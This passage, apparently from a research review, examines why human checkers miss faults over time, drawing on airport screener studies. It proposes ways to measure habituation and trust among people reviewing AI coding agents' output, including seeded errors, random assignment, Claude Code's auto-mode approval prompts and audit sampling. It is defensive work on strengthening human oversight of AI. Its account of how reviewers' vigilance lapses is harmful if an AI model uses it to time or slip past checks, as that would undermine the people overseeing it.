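Buser then ran a four-month field study in which 22 screeners could work for up to an hour instead of the usual 20 minutes. Here too, their catch rate fell over time only when they were handling many images per minute. (The thesis prints the coefficient for this interaction with the opposite sign, apparently by mistake.) At every workload, they rejected fewer bags and decided faster as a session went on. This looks more like screeners requiring stronger evidence to reject a bag than like them getting worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones, but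 without false alarm rates nobody can be sure.

Neither study shows that load caused the decline. In Buser's study, load was the number of images a screener checked per minute, which depends partly on how fast they chose to work. Busy hours may also bring different passengers with different bags. And screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, so the data for the last part of the hour come from people who felt able to go on.

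Buser's laboratory experiment comes closer to separating fatigue from expectation. Each of 71 professional screeners worked two one-hour sessions, one with threats in half of the images and the other with threats in one in eight. Some screeners took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes, and the others worked straight through. The breaks had no effect on detection, although screeners without them reported more distress.

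The screeners' criterion changed after the first 20 minutes. They became more willing to reject bags when threats were common and less willing when threats were rare. Tiredness should have shifted the criterion the same way in both cases, whereas learning how common threats were would shift it in opposite directions. The experiment suggests that people can start accepting more within half an hour because they find few faults, even if they aren't tired. Fatigue may still matter, since an hour may be too short to exhaust a professional. The experiment also didn't involve an AI that screeners could trust, only bags that were more or less likely to contain a threat.

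### Testing reviewers in ordinary work

A company could run parts of the experiment on its own reviewers. Many companies already route pull requests with software, which could assign each one to a randomly chosen qualified reviewer. Reviewers with long and short queues would then get the same mix of changes, just as randomly assigned calls let Andersson and colleagues compare tired and fresh nurses. Random assignment also stops reviewers from saving difficult changes for a quiet morning.

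A study could use backlogs, which change reviewers' load without their choosing it. When a colleague falls ill, the rest of the team has more to review, but their experience of the AI is the same as the week before. This works only if the extra material is of the usual kind, which it wasn't at the company that He and colleagues studied.

Changes in trust are harder to find. A widely reported failure of one coding agent should make reviewers warier of that agent without making them less tired. If they then catch more faults in its code, but not in another agent's code from the same week, trust was part of the reason they had been missing faults. The effect may not last long. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people,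 so the result needs replicating. If the effect is that brief, a researcher who compared whole months before and after the failure could easily miss it.

Model updates are a less reliable test of trust because reviewers who know about an update may become more lenient just as the AI starts making fewer mistakes. Seeding the code with errors that are equally hard to catch before and after the update would separate the two effects.

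Changes to a product can also test habituation. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers, Enterprise customers still had to opt in. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to asking for manual approval after it has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Researchers could then show the same harmless seeded prompt to people who had seen few prompts for weeks and to people who still answered them all day. If habituation is the main problem, the first group should read it more carefully. Enterprise customers may differ in other ways, and users of auto mode might also have come to trust the agent more, so a company would get a more reliable comparison by switching its customers over in random order.

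Audits can replace seeded errors where planting them is too risky. An auditor takes a random sample of approved outputs and checks each one thoroughly, without knowing who approved it or how busy they were. *Counting the Bandages* points out that auditors miss errors too, but if they miss the same share in two groups, the audit understates any difference between the groups and can't create one.

Auditors have to check a large sample of the approved outputs. Suppose reviewers approve 950 of 1,000 outputs, and 40 of the 50 they reject are bad. If auditors check 100 of the approved outputs and find two bad ones, that suggests reviewers approved about 19 bad outputs. The catch rate, meaning the share of bad outputs that reviewers reject, would then be 40 out of 59, or 68%. But with only two bad outputs found, the 95% interval for the share of approved outputs that are bad runs from 0.2% to 7%,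 so the true catch rate could be anywhere from 37% to 95%.

*Habituation at the Gate* recommends auditing reviewers who approve many changes in a row. A long run of approvals is weak evidence by itself, since a reviewer who rejects 3% of outputs at random will approve the next 50 in a row 22% of the time. An auditor would also need approvals from short runs for comparison. By sampling both, the auditor could check whether later approvals in a run contain more faults than earlier ones, which no one can tell from the approval log alone.
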